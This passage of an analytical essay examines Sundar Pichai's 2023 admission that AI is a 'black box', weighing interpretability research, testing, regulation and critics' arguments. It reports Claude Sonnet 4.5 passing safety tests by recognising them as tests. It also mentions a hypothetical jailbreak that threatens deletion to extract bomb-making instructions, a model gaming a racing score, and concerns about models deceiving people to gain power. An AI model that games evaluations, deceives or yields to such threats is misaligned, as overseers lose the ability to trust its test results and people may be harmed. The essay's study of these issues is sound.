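Demichelis thinks that complete transparency is impossible in principle. He published the argument in French in 2024 and in English in March 2026. He compares an explanation to a map, which is useful because it leaves things out. A complete explanation of a network would therefore be as unwieldy as the network, he says, and seeing all the calculations would not amount to understanding.

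Demichelis's deeper argument is about language. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its position, and the linguist can't tell which from the pointing alone. The same problem arises with image classifiers. One came to associate "wolf" with snow because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Demichelis adds that people learn words through use, and that any rule for applying a word would need another rule for applying the first. Engineers turned to neural networks because nobody could write down such rules. In his view, the network has no rule for calling something a cat, so nobody will find one by looking inside it.

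Interpretability researchers could accept the point about maps and continue their work. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams simplifications and include the error nodes to show how much is missing. Researchers could also reply that they are not looking for rules of meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the field as a search for the mechanisms by which a model works, and researchers can test a claim about a mechanism by intervening, as they did when they exchanged Texas for California. Demichelis discusses LIME and SHAP, two older techniques that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a result. His argument is more convincing against them than against experiments on a model's interior. The wolf example even supports the researchers, since they discovered that the program was relying on snow.

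Quine's problem does return when researchers label what they find. One neuron in Cammarata's study seemed to respond to the *Titanic* and to have some unrelated functions. Many of those turned out to be predictions that the word "boat" was coming next, which the labelling tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Further tests can correct such a label, but they cannot prove that no better one exists. So Demichelis is probably right that some ambiguity will always remain, though other sciences make progress under the same limit on certainty. He himself considers imperfect interpretation useful, and thinks it would be unacceptable not to attempt it when AI systems can discriminate against people.

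### Pichai's statement, part by part

| What Pichai said | In April 2023 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field do not fully understand an aspect of AI | True | Still true |
| They call it a "black box" | True, though developers could see inside | Still true, and looser than before, since tools can now interpret some of what is inside |
| They can't quite tell why it said something or got it wrong | True of nearly every answer, and if anything too mild | True of most answers; for some short ones, researchers have a partial explanation that they have tested |
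| They have "some ideas" | True | Too modest, since some of the ideas have passed experimental tests |
| Their ability to understand it "gets better over time" | A reasonable expectation, with little to show yet for large language models | Right about the tools, but full explanation remains distant and newer models do more of their reasoning unwritten |

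## What the admission has been used to argue

Pelley's challenge was that Google had released a system it did not fully understand. To count as an objection, it needs some steps that he left out:

1. Google's engineers cannot explain why the system behaves as it does.
2. If nobody can explain a system's behaviour, nobody can show that it is safe.
3. A company should not release a product to the public until someone has shown that it is safe.
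4. Google should therefore not have released Bard.

Pichai had just conceded most of the first step, and his remark was true of nearly every answer a chatbot gave in 2023. The third step is a rule about who bears the burden of proof, which other people soon stated openly. *Safeguarding AI* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2023), a report from New York University's business school, recommended that companies keep generative AI off the market until it is "proven safe and effective" for its intended use. In *Written Testimony* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a provider must show that a product meets set criteria before selling it, and that if this is impossible, "so be it". He said this principle already applies to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches.

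Pichai had answered that rule earlier in the programme. When Pelley asked whether Bard was safe for society, Pichai said he thought so, given that Google had launched it "as an experiment in a limited way". According to CBS News, he was holding back more advanced versions for further testing. He also thought it was good that some of the technology was getting out, because people could begin to debate it.

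This argument has some merit. The UTS web page *Look! It writes bad poetry!*, which quotes a different line from the interview, connects it with the Collingridge dilemma. The dilemma is that a technology's harms often become visible only after its release, when it may be too entrenched to change easily. A small, early release helps only if the company is still willing to withdraw the product. It also makes the public part of the test, whereas Barrett and Hendrix wanted companies to do most of their testing in the laboratory.

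### Can testing stand in for explanation?

The second step is too strong as a general rule, because people often establish that something is safe enough without knowing how it works. Several developers interviewed for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) had few concerns about black boxes when the potential for harm was low. One said that nobody should build a model without some way "to tell when something goes wrong". Testing can meet that condition, which requires only that developers detect failures.

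Language models are harder to test than most products because they accept any text, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Russell described Go programs that an average player could beat with an unusual but legal style, even though they were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. Their many victories were poor evidence of how they would handle positions unlike those in their training.

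Tests also reveal failures without explaining them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a hypothetical tester who discovers that threatening to delete a chatbot makes it give bomb-making instructions. The tester still doesn't know why the safeguard failed or how to repair it. A developer could block that threat and leave the underlying weakness in place. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that developers who know the test cases can make the problem worse by changing the model's answers to them without fixing its flaws.

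Deception is the hardest case for testing. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares questioning a model about its honesty to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the concern is practical when it scored perfectly on certain safety tests because it recognised them as tests.

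Testing can therefore support the claim that a chatbot rarely gives ordinary users dangerous advice, but it cannot show that no prompt will ever produce such advice. Whether that is enough depends on what could go wrong. Good tests could have answered much of what Pelley wanted to know about an experimental chatbot that invented book titles, and he might have learned more by asking which tests Google had run. His argument is much stronger for a system that could help someone make a weapon. Even a full explanation of a model would leave some safety questions open, because it would not show what people will use the model for.

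### The comparison with the human mind

Emily Bender called Pichai's reply about the human mind a "rhetorical sleight of hand". She wrote that Pelley had asked why a company would release systems it doesn't understand, and that companies do not "turn loose" humans on society. AIwire reported that she also objected to the comparison because it invites viewers to imagine Bard as something like a person, whose behaviour everyone else must put up with or patiently improve. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, similarly complained that Pichai had cited ignorance of one subject to justify a release in another.

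Bender is right that Pichai didn't answer the question. Pelley asked about Google's decision to release its system, and no one made a comparable decision about people. But the comparison with people is some reason to doubt that safety requires an explanation, because that requirement would rule out both surgeons and general anaesthetics. Patients rely on a surgeon's training, examinations and record of past operations, although no one can trace the surgeon's decisions through the neurons that produced them. One developer in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* observed that "black box" describes teams and decisions as well as it describes models. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still do not fully know how they cause unconsciousness.

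The comparison with surgeons fails because people have long experience of how other people fail. Someone who passes a difficult examination can usually be trusted with easier questions on the same subject. Chatbots are less predictable, and Russell cites a case in which ChatGPT wrote that an elephant is bigger than a cat and then that neither is bigger than the other. Surgeons can also lose their licences for serious mistakes, but nobody can punish a chatbot. A flaw in a chatbot can affect all its users at once, while a surgeon's mistakes affect only her own patients.

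Medicines are a better comparison, but at most they support outside testing and licensing, not release on Google's own judgement. An anaesthetic has a stated purpose and a known range of doses, and regulators require trials before a company may sell it. Bard had no single purpose, and one of Pichai's reasons for releasing it was to collect feedback from users. It is also unclear what a regulator should test for. Russell conceded that nobody yet knows how to write a safety criterion that would exclude only the AI systems that threaten human survival.

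### Opacity as a reason for alarm

In March 2023, weeks before the broadcast, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter described systems that "not even their creators" can understand, predict or reliably control. The proposed pause went further than Pelley's argument would justify, since it would have stopped companies from building such systems, whereas he objected to their release. Fortune (2023) reported that Pichai did not commit Google to a pause when asked about it.

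Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The sample is small and consists almost entirely of signatories, so it reveals little about AI researchers in general. It does show that people signed without fully endorsing the letter. Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line".

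Struckman and Kupiec trace nearly all the signatories' fears to a lack of understanding. They quote an exchange in which Russell, who also signed, asked Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own. Bubeck, who was then at Microsoft (the paper says OpenAI), replied, "We have no idea." The argument is that developers who do not know why a system does what it does cannot be sure it is pursuing what they asked for. In a racing game, an AI told to maximise its score may drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. A more powerful system could misread its instructions with worse results. Other signatories saw a failure of professional standards. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, pointed out that civil engineers do not try out a new kind of bridge on the public.

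Opacity explains less of the interviewees' worry about AI than Struckman and Kupiec suggest. The interviewees also worried about phishing emails, cloned voices and lost jobs, all of which a fully transparent model could cause. Struckman and Kupiec also wrongly state that developers can see only inputs and outputs, a mistake Russell avoided in his Senate testimony.

Amodei, who heads a company that sells these models, makes the argument more fully in his essay. He attributes many of the risks of generative AI to opacity. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour that they did not intend, so they struggle to rule it out. They can find the tricks that defeat a model's safeguards only by trying them. Opacity also obscures the evidence that would settle the dispute over how dangerous AI is. Amodei wrote that nobody had solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people to gain power, partly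 because researchers could not catch a model "red-handed". He had some sympathy both for people who found the theoretical case for such behaviour compelling and for those who found it laughable.

He also wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He was betting that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, much as doctors use an MRI scan. By his own estimates, that could be years after such systems arrived. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but in December 2026 its researchers still did not trust their best tools as a main line of defence.

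Amodei accepts much of Pelley's argument but does not conclude that companies should stop releasing models. He recommends more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on exporting chips to China, which he hopes would allow more time for the research. He thinks it is too early for governments to mandate the scans, because it isn't clear what a law should require. These conclusions suit Anthropic, which also hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, though that does not make them wrong. Russell's conclusion is harsher. In a September 2025 statement reproduced in ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, he says developers cannot comply with any effective regulation "because they do not understand what they are building".

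### Mystery as advertising

Margaret Mitchell saw the broadcast as publicity, writing that belief in "magic" properties "serves Google's PR goals". Bender told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes it harder to write appropriate regulation, and that the public should not let companies shift accountability onto "the so-called AI systems themselves".

An admission of ignorance can work as advertising because a machine that surprises its makers sounds more powerful than one that learned Bengali from Bengali web pages. Google's response to the criticism partly supports this. Its spokesman said PaLM had learned its skills "on its own" and called this "an impressive achievement", which praised both the model and the company. But nobody has shown that Pichai intended his answer as promotion, and CBS, not Pichai, placed it after the Bengali story.

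The charge also fits Pichai less well than some others in his industry. A book extract in Fortune (2024) accuses technology companies of exaggerating the quality of AI while playing down the need to regulate it, but Pichai told Pelley that society needed regulations, laws against abuse and international treaties. He added that such questions are "not for a company to decide". That is a reasonable view of democracy, but as a reply to Bender it would not settle who was responsible for releasing Bard.

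Bender and Mitchell can be right about this even if Amodei is right about opacity. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) notes that people use "black box" both to say that nobody knows how a system works and to complain that its opacity blocks public scrutiny. Google could not explain how PaLM produced a Bengali sentence, but it could check the training data for Bengali. A company also knows which tests it ran and who approved the release. Mitchell suspected that Google did not understand its system, and thought it had an incentive not to. Barrett and Hendrix likewise treat secrecy and poor understanding as separate problems, and ask companies to disclose their data sources and safety tests while researchers work on interpretability. Not understanding how a model works does not excuse the company that releases it and, if anything, gives the company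 more to justify.

The two camps do disagree about priorities. In May 2023 Fortune reported concern that talk of superhuman machines was distracting people from safeguards on existing products. Mitchell was upset that Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had recently begun warning about AI, had not spoken out during his decade at Google, particularly after the company forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. Yet many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were also preoccupied with present harms, so the camps are less divided than they appeared in public.

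### Who quotes Pichai, and what he has said since

The black-box remark was widely reported but rarely appears in later arguments about AI. Russell and Amodei make much the same point without mentioning it, and the pause letter came before it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) quotes only Pichai's sentence about the human mind. It uses the sentence in a discussion of consciousness to support the claim that some mystery will always remain, though Pichai did not say the mystery was permanent.

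Campaigners have preferred to quote other remarks by Pichai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Answers Now* (2023) asks AI companies whether they fully understand how their systems work and, if not, whether this makes it hard to ensure safety. This is nearly the same as Pelley's challenge, but the Pichai quotation it includes is about AI keeping him up at night. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, quotes only a later remark about catastrophe. When the original clip went viral again on social media, NDTV repeated the Bengali story alongside the black-box remark and attributed both to Pichai.

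Pichai has since spoken more directly about risk than about understanding. In an interview that Search Engine Journal analysed, he was asked whether AI is reliable and whether Google should bear responsibility for it. He repeatedly answered that people can also turn to search engines, journalists, doctors and teachers. He had similarly broadened a question about Google's product when he brought up the human mind.

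On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025, Pichai discussed "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic because all of humanity would unite to prevent a catastrophe if the danger were great enough. His optimism depends on people recognising the danger in time. If Amodei is right that opacity hides the evidence, the models' makers may be unable to warn them.
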